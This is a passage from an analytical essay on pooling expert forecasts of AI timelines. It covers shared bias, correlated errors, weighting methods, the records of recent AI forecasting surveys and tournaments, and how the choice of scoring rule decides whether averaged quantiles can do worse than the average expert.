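When the experts share a bias of two standard deviations, averaging barely helps, even if their errors are otherwise independent. Each expert has about a 98% chance of being too late, so there are few early errors to cancel the late ones. The expected loss is 1.01σ for a single expert and 1.00σ for the pool. One unbiased expert would do much better than these ten together, with an expected loss of 0.4σ.

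Squared error obscures this difference. In the same example, with independent errors and a bias of 2σ, each expert's mean squared error is 5σ² and the pool's is 4.1σ². The pool is 18% better by this measure, although its absolute error has barely improved. Shared bias can also distort estimates of ρ. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that averaging the products of two forecasters' errors without first subtracting each forecaster's mean error mixes covariance with shared bias. In the example above, this method would give a correlation of 0.8 even though the true ρ is zero. Putting 0.8 into the formula for unbiased experts would predict a 9% reduction in pinball loss, but the actual reduction is 0.8%. Diebold and colleagues compute their sample figures without subtracting the means, so their values of ρ may include some shared bias.

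Experts can disagree and still share a bias. Suppose one panel of three experts gives medians of 2039, 2040 and 2041, and another gives 2034, 2040 and 2046. The second panel disagrees more, but both have a pooled median of 2040.

| Arrival | Average loss, close panel | Average loss, spread-out panel | Loss of either pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2037 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 |

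If the capability arrives in 2033, every forecast on both panels is too late, and the second panel gains nothing from its disagreement. If it arrives in 2037, only the second panel has forecasts on both sides of the outcome, so only that panel gains from pooling. Its pooled forecast is still no more accurate than the first panel's. The gain is larger because its members did worse on average. A large gain is therefore no reason to prefer a panel, and a small one can mean either that the experts all erred in the same direction or that they agreed on roughly the right answer.

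Shared bias doesn't cancel out when estimates are averaged, and an experiment on groups found that it also makes people's later estimates worse. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), participants made estimates, saw their peers' estimates and revised their own. The further a group's average first estimate was from the evidence, the larger its members' later errors, even after accounting for each person's own starting bias. People in more biased groups also gave more weight to their peers' estimates. Timeline experts who read each other's forecasts before answering could reinforce a shared bias in the same way.

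### Why one event cannot reveal the correlation

When a capability arrives, we learn each expert's error but not how correlated the experts' errors are. Correlation describes how errors move together across questions, and a single event gives only one error per expert.

The medians of experts A, B and C from the earlier example show the difficulty. They were 2031, 2038 and 2051, with a mean of 2040. In the model without bias, the expected variance among the experts' answers is σ²(1 − ρ). Their actual variance is 103 when one divides by n − 1, as is usual for a sample. Very different pairs of ρ and σ fit this number:

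| Assumed ρ | Implied σ of one expert's error | Implied standard deviation of the pool's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 6 years |
| 0.6 | 16 years | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 32 years | 31 years |

If AI arrived in 2033, the pool would be seven years too late. A miss of that size would be unsurprising under all three assumptions, and a common bias of seven years would explain it just as well. Asking more experts would not help, because even a thousand answers would still share one draw of the common error, though they would measure the spread precisely.

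A panel's answers to many questions with known outcomes can separate these possibilities. Each expert's mean error shows the bias, and how the experts' errors vary together around their means shows the correlation. The errors first need a common scale, since missing by five years is worse for a two-year forecast than for a fifty-year one. Cooke uses the percentile of the expert's own distribution at which the true value fell. On this scale, the mean correlation between experts was 0.39. If errors in years had the same correlation, a panel of 17, about the average size in Cooke's data, would be worth between two and three independent experts.

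Cooke also looked at just whether each expert's median was above or below the truth. Experts on the same panel fell on the same side much more often than independent experts would. The correlation between experts was weaker for whether their 90% intervals contained the truth. This suggests that shared errors may hurt the pooled median more than the ends of the pooled interval, although the panels covered many subjects and were not specifically about AI.

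Such estimates need a lot of data. With more than 200 quarters of outcomes, Diebold and colleagues still had standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08 on the correlation for inflation. AI milestones would provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because faster progress than expected would bring many of them forward together.

### Weighting and adjusting for correlated experts

If the errors' variances and correlations are known, one can choose weights that minimise the variance of the pooled error. Wang and colleagues trace the method to Bates and Granger (1969). In matrix notation, the weights are

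w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

where Σ is the table of the experts' error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. For two experts, the weight on the first is

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose their errors have standard deviations of 10 and 20 years. At ρ = 0, the better expert gets a weight of 0.8. At ρ = 0.6, the better expert gets 1.08 and the other gets −0.08. The second expert's answer is now useful mainly for estimating the shared error, so the formula subtracts a little of it. The benefit is tiny, since the pooled error has a standard deviation of 9.9 years, compared with 10 for the better expert alone and 13.6 for a plain average.

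The guarantee also doesn't hold when a weight is negative. If the better expert says 2030 and the other says 2060, these weights give a pooled year of about 2027.7. If the capability arrives in 2045, each expert is wrong by 15 years and the pool by more than 17, even though the outcome falls between the two experts' forecasts.

Estimating the weights is harder than calculating them, because ten experts have 55 variances and covariances to estimate, and errors in these estimates carry over into the weights. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat theoretically better weights in practice, which researchers call the "forecast combination puzzle". *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of past cases needed to learn a nearly optimal way of combining forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts if their information can be correlated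 in any way, but doesn't depend on the number of experts if their information is independent given the outcome.

Estimating a single correlation for all pairs of experts requires less data. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* does this but allows for differences in skill, and its method outperformed others on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with short track records. If the experts are also equally skilled, the best weights are equal and the method reduces to the plain mean. Krüger extends the conditions under which equal weights are optimal from squared error to a wider family of scores that includes the CRPS. But those results are for the linear pool, and the family excludes the pinball loss for a single quantile.

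Weighting experts by accuracy while ignoring correlation can give a less accurate forecast than the best expert alone. In a simulation, *Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026) weighted several estimators by the inverse of their mean squared errors and compared the result with the best single estimator. When the estimators' errors were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the weighted average had a 42% lower absolute error. The advantage fell to 15% at ρ = 0.4 and 4% at ρ = 0.6, and at ρ = 0.8 the weighted average was 5% worse. An average using weights fitted by regression, which can adjust for shared errors, was still 2% better than the best estimator at ρ = 0.8.

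Averaging with positive weights cannot remove a bias that all the experts share, because the average always lies between the earliest and latest years they name. If every expert's year is too late, the average is too late as well. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) treats removing bias as a separate step that should come before combining forecasts. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, propose adding a fraction of the pool's previous error to its next forecast. They find that this often improves accuracy by more than the original combining did. But the method requires a series of forecasts whose errors persist from one period to the next, and a forecast of when a capability will first arrive has no earlier error to use.

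Another approach, which needs no track record, is to ask a second question. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for an estimate and for a prediction of the average estimate that others will give. People who hold private evidence for an early date, but know that the shared evidence suggests a later one, will expect others to answer later than they do. The gap between the average estimate and the average prediction therefore indicates whether the private evidence favors an earlier or later date. Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, uses this gap to correct for the excessive influence of shared information. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes a stronger correction, which moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by twice the gap. If experts' own medians averaged 2040 and their predictions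 of the others' average were 2043 on average, the corrected year would be 2034.

The corrected forecast isn't an average of the experts' own years, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If all the experts said 2040 and the capability arrived in 2043, the corrected forecast would be nine years too early, while each expert would be only three years too early. Pivoting also depends on experts knowing that their view differs from the common one. If they all make the same mistake and expect everyone else to make it too, the two averages are equal and the correction is zero.

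## Do AI forecasters err on the same side?

On questions about AI that have resolved since 2021, forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. But a group with unusually short timelines erred in both directions about 2025, and the best-known fast scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Most of these questions had forecasters predict a test score on a given date, whereas a timeline predicts when AI will have a given ability. Still, someone who underestimates how fast scores will rise will also predict dates that are too late.

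### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

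Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
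| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups put the chance of each of these four results below 50%. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening. But progress in language models drove all four, so they count as fewer than four independent tests.

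These probabilities cannot show whether the participants bracketed the outcome, because once a yes-or-no event has happened, every probability below 100% was too low. Forecasts of a quantity are more informative, and the institute published medians for two questions about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The average of the two medians, $4.00, misses by $3.50, which is also the average of the two groups' misses, so averaging the forecasts gains nothing. The same is true of the question about carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, where the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes and the outcome was 0.01.

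Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Participants who were cautious about all new technology would not have made both this mistake and the one about AI.

Combining forecasts still helped over the tournament as a whole. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But this result covers all 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, and the guarantee doesn't apply to medians. If three experts name 2030, 2030 and 2060 and the event comes in 2060, the median misses by 30 years, while the experts miss by 20 years on average.

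Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. The combined forecasts may have beaten the no-change algorithm but did not beat the trend algorithm. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, although the experts had given the AI results higher probabilities.

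### Forecasts for a fixed date

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned an earlier series of forecasts, which began in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of June in each of the next four years. For the first year they expected 12.7% on MATH, but the best score was 50.3%.

The errors were more mixed in the second year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several sets of forecasts, including his own from July 2022. He slightly overestimated the MATH score of 69.6%, which fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly underestimated the MMLU score, which fell at his 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did a little better. The MATH result fell within Hypermind's range, but the MMLU result was far above it.

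*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from this series that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt suspects the researchers improved partly because they put in more effort. He based his impression of experts in the first year on hallway conversations, but in the second year they made formal forecasts with small payments for accuracy.

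The best data on individual forecasters come from AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025. Most of its 421 respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table shows how they did, using figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column covers the 111 to 149 people per question who gave a valid 80% interval.

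| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
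| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share of intervals in that row may refer to the lower figure.)

Five of the seven median forecasts were too low, though two of those were nearly exact, and the other two were too high. Since these are medians, at least half of the respondents underestimated revenue, and at least half overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. So these forecasters shared errors on particular questions, but not always in the same direction.

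The last column gives further evidence that respondents, though reasonably calibrated overall, tended to miss on the same questions. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. If respondents were well calibrated and their errors independent, the share for each question should also be close to 80%, usually within about seven points. Instead it ranged from 58% to 87%. The lowest share was on revenue, where 47 of 111 people missed.

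Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how averaging can reduce error. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. If we treat the two groups of respondents as two forecasters, their average error is about 20%, but the midpoint of their forecasts is only about 10% too low. Averaging the forecasts halves the error because the two groups relied on different evidence and erred in opposite directions.

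### Milestones that arrived early

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also supplied the forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) quoted earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as a monthly survey of 339 experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, participants forecast the longest "time horizon" that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, devised this measure. METR times human experts on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to a given level, here 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record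 was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

If that were also the year's final figure, the public's median would be slightly too low and the other two slightly too high. The three medians would miss by 16 minutes on average and their mean by 12, so averaging them would reduce the error by about four minutes. If the final figure is above 3.5 hours, all three medians are too low and averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

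A higher figure is very likely. On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, a horizon of 3.1 hours in early May would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September from models' scores on a broader index of capabilities.

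The same wave included a true timeline question: in what year will a model first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours? The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the reconstruction is even roughly right, the answer is 2026. The three medians are then too late by 4, 2 and 11 years, and averaging them gives a forecast that is 5.7 years too late, the same as their average error.

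LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, were out of date even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so at least half of the experts' forecasts for 2026 were too low. The error is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader noted that four earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

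The panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, one of which had been solved at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 on whether AI would solve one or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040 and, according to Bazir, a 20% chance by 2030. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. At least half of the experts had given the event no more than a 20% chance by 2030, so their 20% quantiles were too late. A forecaster who held both median views would have put the 50% year at about 2037.

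A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of doing this by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. But their medians bracket the outcome only if some of them thought in 2025 that AI would more likely than not do this within about 14 months, and a high probability for 2040 doesn't imply that.

The panel's FrontierMath forecast has not resolved yet. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts had medians of 90% or more. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The November proof suggests that 75% may be too low, although even an important proof does not determine the score on several hundred set problems.

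Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, is one of the few individuals to publish a full set of quantiles. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January her 20%, 50% and 80% quantiles for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year were 15, 24 and 40 hours. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If that guess is right, even her 80% quantile was less than half the outcome.

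Traders had expected even slower progress. In December 2025, those on the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* gave a 69% chance that the best horizon among models released by the end of August would be under 12 hours. METR's estimate reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

Such cases deserve less weight because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2026 but cannot resolve "no" before the deadline. Early resolutions therefore come disproportionately from milestones that arrived sooner than people expected, and counting them exaggerates how much forecasters tend to err toward late dates. Fixed-date questions, such as those for 2025, don't have this problem, and their record is more mixed.

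### Forecasts that were too fast

The clearest overestimates come from people who expected AI to speed up its own development. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, showed METR's 80% time horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025. That August, commenters on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the newly released GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. LEAP's baseline for April 2026 was still 1.5 hours. The scenario also put SWE-bench scores at 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best result was about 75% at that time and 80.9% four months later.

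Another fast scenario for 2025 had the 50% time horizon reaching eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had found the arguments for very fast progress "reasonably compelling", but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that the horizon was doubling around every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Progress was faster than the old trend and slower than the fast scenario, so a panel with one member expecting each would have bracketed the outcome. A panel gains more from members who differ in this way than from another expert who extends the same trend.

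There is less evidence on economic effects and adoption, and it shows errors in both directions. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly twice the median forecast, while public concern about technology was less than a third of its median forecast. The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues said generative AI would assist with 18% of Americans' working time by 2030, but this question and most others on adoption won't resolve for years.

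Tests on real work suggest that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI systems are. Naam compares the reconstructed 26.7-hour horizon with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The reconstruction is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also considers the objections that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead. The figures do not show that the forecasters of METR's measure were too optimistic, since nobody had asked them about work inside companies. But anyone who used the benchmark to predict performance on ordinary work would have expected far too much.

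### Why the errors are shared

Forecasters see the same news, and the announcement of o3 moved the typical FrontierMath forecast from well below the outcome to slightly above it. In 2022 the model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50% in one step. In the first stage of the tournament, around the time of Minerva's release, superforecasters gave the 2024 score only a 5% chance of exceeding 55%. The best score passed 55% by mid-2023.

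Forecasters also start from the same numbers. AI Digest told its respondents that the three companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI that was four months old. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. The old figure accounts for part of the shared error, but more of it came from revenue unexpectedly growing 4.8 times. LEAP's question on working time had a similar flaw, because it gave a current level of 2% when a later version of the same research implied 4.1%. Forecasters who worked upwards from 2% would tend to end up too low.

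Shared trend lines have the same effect. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and set her median at 24 to allow for recent acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Everyone who extends the trend in the usual way assumes the two steps are equally hard.

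Mismeasuring the outcome can also create an error that all forecasters share. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. If METR's published horizon for a model is too high, every forecast of it will look too low by the same amount.

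Herding, in which people copy each other's forecasts, is harder to demonstrate. Tournament participants read each other's arguments, and at least one cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the groups still underestimated it. Discussion may have pulled their forecasts together, though the AI Digest survey shows similar clustering without the tournament's staged debates. One participant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores lowered the forecasts of less informed forecasters.

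LEAP's data allow a rough check on how large the shared errors could be. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. In the earlier model without bias, the variance among experts' answers is σ²(1 − ρ), where σ is the typical size of an error and ρ the correlation between experts' errors. If the experts' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors, disagreement this large implies a correlation of about zero. A correlation of 0.6 would require errors about 1.6 times as large as the stated uncertainty, so if LEAP's experts have strongly correlated errors, they are probably overconfident.

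### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Forecasters who underestimate AI's test scores don't necessarily predict AGI too late. Someone may expect scores to rise quickly and still put AGI decades away, because tests leave out much of what jobs require. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who disagree about AGI dates largely because they disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 and those who expected this later did about equally well on the benchmark questions, with no statistically significant difference.

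The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Short-run accuracy is therefore little help in choosing whose long-run forecasts to trust.

METR warns against reading its time horizons as progress towards replacing workers. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any eight-hour job. The human times come from people who were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and security. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success.

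Even within software, AI models do better on automatic tests than under human review. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Under the maintainers' review, one Claude model's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8. Newsroom America reports a similar gap in METR's November assessment, which asked models to design new AI evaluations and found that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

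Experts could therefore be too late about benchmarks and too early about AGI. Suppose a panel's forecasts of the eight-hour horizon are all several years late, but reliable work in ordinary offices takes ten years longer to follow than the panel expects. Their AGI years would then be too early, and moving them even earlier to correct for the benchmark error would make them worse. If office work instead follows the benchmarks quickly, the same experts will be too late on both.

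The 2030 questions will test this more directly. One question in the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

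## Under which scoring rules can the averaged quantiles do worse?

Whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists is a yes-or-no question, so forecasters answer it with a probability instead of a year. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes the Brier score and the logarithmic score as the most studied and most frequently used rules for such forecasts. Both rules are proper, but the averaged quantiles can still score worse than the average expert under either one. A proper rule gives each forecaster an incentive to report honestly. It does not have to make the penalty convex in the years the experts name, which is what guarantees that averaging their quantiles scores no worse.

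### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. For a date on a continuous scale, the score instead uses the probability density at the outcome, which is the slope of the forecaster's CDF there.

Suppose two experts both forecast with bell curves centred on the year in which the capability does arrive. One curve has a standard deviation of 1 year and the other of 9 years. The score of a bell curve at its own centre is

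ln σ + ½ ln(2π), or about ln σ + 0.92

The experts therefore score 0.92 and 3.12, for an average of 2.02. Averaging their quantiles gives a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 5 years, which scores 2.53.

The pool always does worse than the experts do on average if they are all centred on the outcome and differ only in confidence. The mean of the logarithms of their standard deviations is the logarithm of the geometric mean, here √(1 × 9) = 3, while the pool's score uses the arithmetic mean, here 5. The arithmetic mean of unequal positive numbers is always larger than their geometric mean.

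The pool scores better than the average expert when the outcome is more than about 1.5 years from the centre. An outcome d years from the centre adds a penalty of d²/(2σ²) to the score, which is largest for the confident expert. At five years, the experts' average score is 8.35 and the pool's is 3.03.

Averaging quantiles can rule out a year that every expert thought likely. Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance that the capability arrives in 2028 and 50% that it arrives in 2038, while another gives 50% to 2038 and 50% to 2048. Averaging 2028 and 2038 gives 2033 for the lower half of the probability levels, and averaging 2038 and 2048 gives 2043 for the upper half, so the pool gives 2038 no chance. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so if the capability arrives in 2038, each expert scores 0.69 and the pool's penalty is infinite. The pool and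 the average expert would tie under the CRPS, because it also gives credit for probability placed near the outcome.

One can build a similar counterexample on whatever time scale the analyst uses for averaging, because differences in logarithmic score between forecasts stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the forecast quantity. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) note this property in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*.

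Bracher and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score needs a full distribution, so it can't be used for forecasts stated as intervals. For most timeline surveys, an analyst would have to fit curves to the experts' answers before the averaged quantiles could do worse than the average expert under this score.

### The Brier score for one deadline

The Brier score for "by 2030" is the squared error of the probability given to arrival by then. Suppose one expert spreads all probability evenly over 2027–2029 and another over 2047–2049. Their probabilities of arrival by 2030 are 100% and 0%. If the event comes in 2028, they score 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast spread over 2037–2039. The averaged forecast therefore has a 0% probability of arrival by 2030 and scores 1.

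The pool can also score worse than the average expert when the event has not happened. If the first expert were certain of 2028 and the second of 2031, the pool would be certain of the middle of 2029. If the event had not happened by the end of 2030, the experts' scores would average 0.5 and the pool would again score 1.

Most forecasting contests ask for probabilities of discrete events, according to *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Even for continuous quantities, contests often divide the range into bins and ask for a probability for each. An analyst who averages experts' years and enters the result in such a contest is not guaranteed to score no worse than the average expert.

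The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all possible deadlines, and yet it keeps the guarantee. The same two experts show how. Treat 2027–2029 as a two-year stretch with the event at its midpoint. Adding the Brier scores over each range of deadlines gives these totals:

| Deadlines | Average expert | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 to 2037 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2039 to 2047 | 4.0 | 0 |
| All others | 1.9 | 1.7 |
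| Total (CRPS) | 9.9 | 9.7 |

For deadlines between 2029 and 2037, the pool wrongly implies that the event has not happened, while one of the two experts is right. For deadlines between 2039 and 2047, the pool is right and one expert is still wrong. The pool's losses at the earlier deadlines cannot exceed its gains elsewhere, because the CRPS is also an integral of pinball losses, and the guarantee holds for each of them.

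Gneiting and Raftery describe two ways of adding weights to such a total, both of which give proper scores. The first weights the probability levels, for example to stress the 10% quantile, and keeps the guarantee, which also holds for the weighted interval score. The second weights the deadlines, for example to stress the next ten years, and can remove the guarantee. The Brier score for 2030 is the extreme case, with all the weight on one deadline. Weighting deadlines has the same effect as stretching some parts of the time axis and shrinking others.

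### Every proper score for a quantile

Stretching the time axis also gives other proper scores for a single quantile. Let s be any function of the year that never decreases. Gneiting and Raftery's general family, written as a penalty for naming year q at probability level p when the event comes in year y, is

p × (s(y) − s(q)) if the event comes after the named year;

(1 − p) × (s(q) − s(y)) if the event comes before it.

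When s(x) = x, this rule is the pinball loss. Other increasing functions s still reward honest reports because they preserve order. If half of an expert's probability lies before 2031, half also lies before s(2031) on the new scale.

Gneiting and Raftery did not know whether their family contained every proper score for a quantile. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), crediting Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), states that the family contains every such score that is zero for a perfect forecast, never negative, and smooth in the named year except where that year equals the outcome.

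Only one kind of s gives the guarantee for plain averages of years. We can see this from how the penalty changes as the named year moves between any two years a and b, with a before b.

If the event comes after b, every year between a and b is too early, and the penalty is a constant minus p × s(q). The penalty is convex only if s is concave between a and b, meaning that a straight line joining two points on the graph of s never runs above the graph.

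If the event comes before a, every year between a and b is too late, and the penalty is (1 − p) × s(q) minus a constant. The penalty is convex between a and b only if s is convex there.

Either outcome could happen, so s must be both concave and convex there, which makes it a straight line. The same argument applies to any other pair of years, so s must be linear throughout.

The guarantee also requires the penalty to be convex. For two equally weighted experts, the penalty for the year halfway between their answers must be no more than the average of their two penalties. A continuous function that satisfies this for every pair of years is convex. So among the smooth scores that Gneiting's theorem covers, only the pinball loss and its multiples are both proper for a quantile and certain to meet the guarantee.

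A score can also have the guarantee without being proper. The absolute percentage error divides the size of the miss by the true value. This changes the slopes of the penalty but leaves it convex in the forecast, so averaged waiting times score no worse than the average expert. But the score rewards forecasts that are too early. An expert who considers waits of 2, 10 and 20 years equally likely has a median of 10 years. Forecasting 10 years gives an expected error of 150%, while forecasting 2 years gives 57%. Gneiting warns that this measure tends to support severe underforecasts.

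### Waiting times on a log scale

There are good reasons to score forecasts by ratios instead of differences. A forecast of 4 years for something that takes 2 seems worse than a forecast of 32 years for something that takes 30, though both are off by 2 years. Ratios also suit uncertainty about the speed of progress. If a capability is 10 years away at today's pace, it would take 5 years at double the pace and 20 years at half the pace, and a 10-year forecast would be off by the same amount on a log scale in either case.

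Bosse and colleagues make a similar case for epidemics, where errors in an outbreak's growth rate become lopsided errors in the number of cases. They rescored forecasts by seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on a log scale. The new scores penalized models more for missing the start of a rise and less for missing the fall after a peak. The ranking of models on a single forecast mostly stayed the same, but rankings based on average scores changed considerably. On the original scale, the penalty grew roughly as the 0.83 to 0.89 power of the predicted number, so large outbreaks dominated the averages. Questions about distant AI milestones could dominate a set of timeline scores in the same way.

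With s(x) the logarithm of the waiting time, the penalty at the median is half the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual waits. The medians of A, B and C were 2031, 2038 and 2051, or 5, 12 and 25 years from 2026. If the capability arrives after 3 years, their penalties are

½ ln(5/3) = 0.26, ½ ln(12/3) = 0.69 and ½ ln(25/3) = 1.06

The experts' penalties average 0.67. The pooled wait of 14 years has a penalty of ½ ln(14/3) = 0.77. The pool does worse than the average expert because C's extra years count in full toward the mean wait, while the log penalty rises less with each additional year of lateness.

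When all the experts are too late, scoring on a log scale makes the pool do worse than the average expert, unless they all name the same year. When all are too early, it makes the pool do better, even without bracketing. For these three experts, the pool does worse if the capability arrives within about 6.8 years of 2026 and better if it arrives later. The guarantee therefore fails on a log scale when every expert expects progress too late, which is the most worrying case given the record on AI benchmarks.

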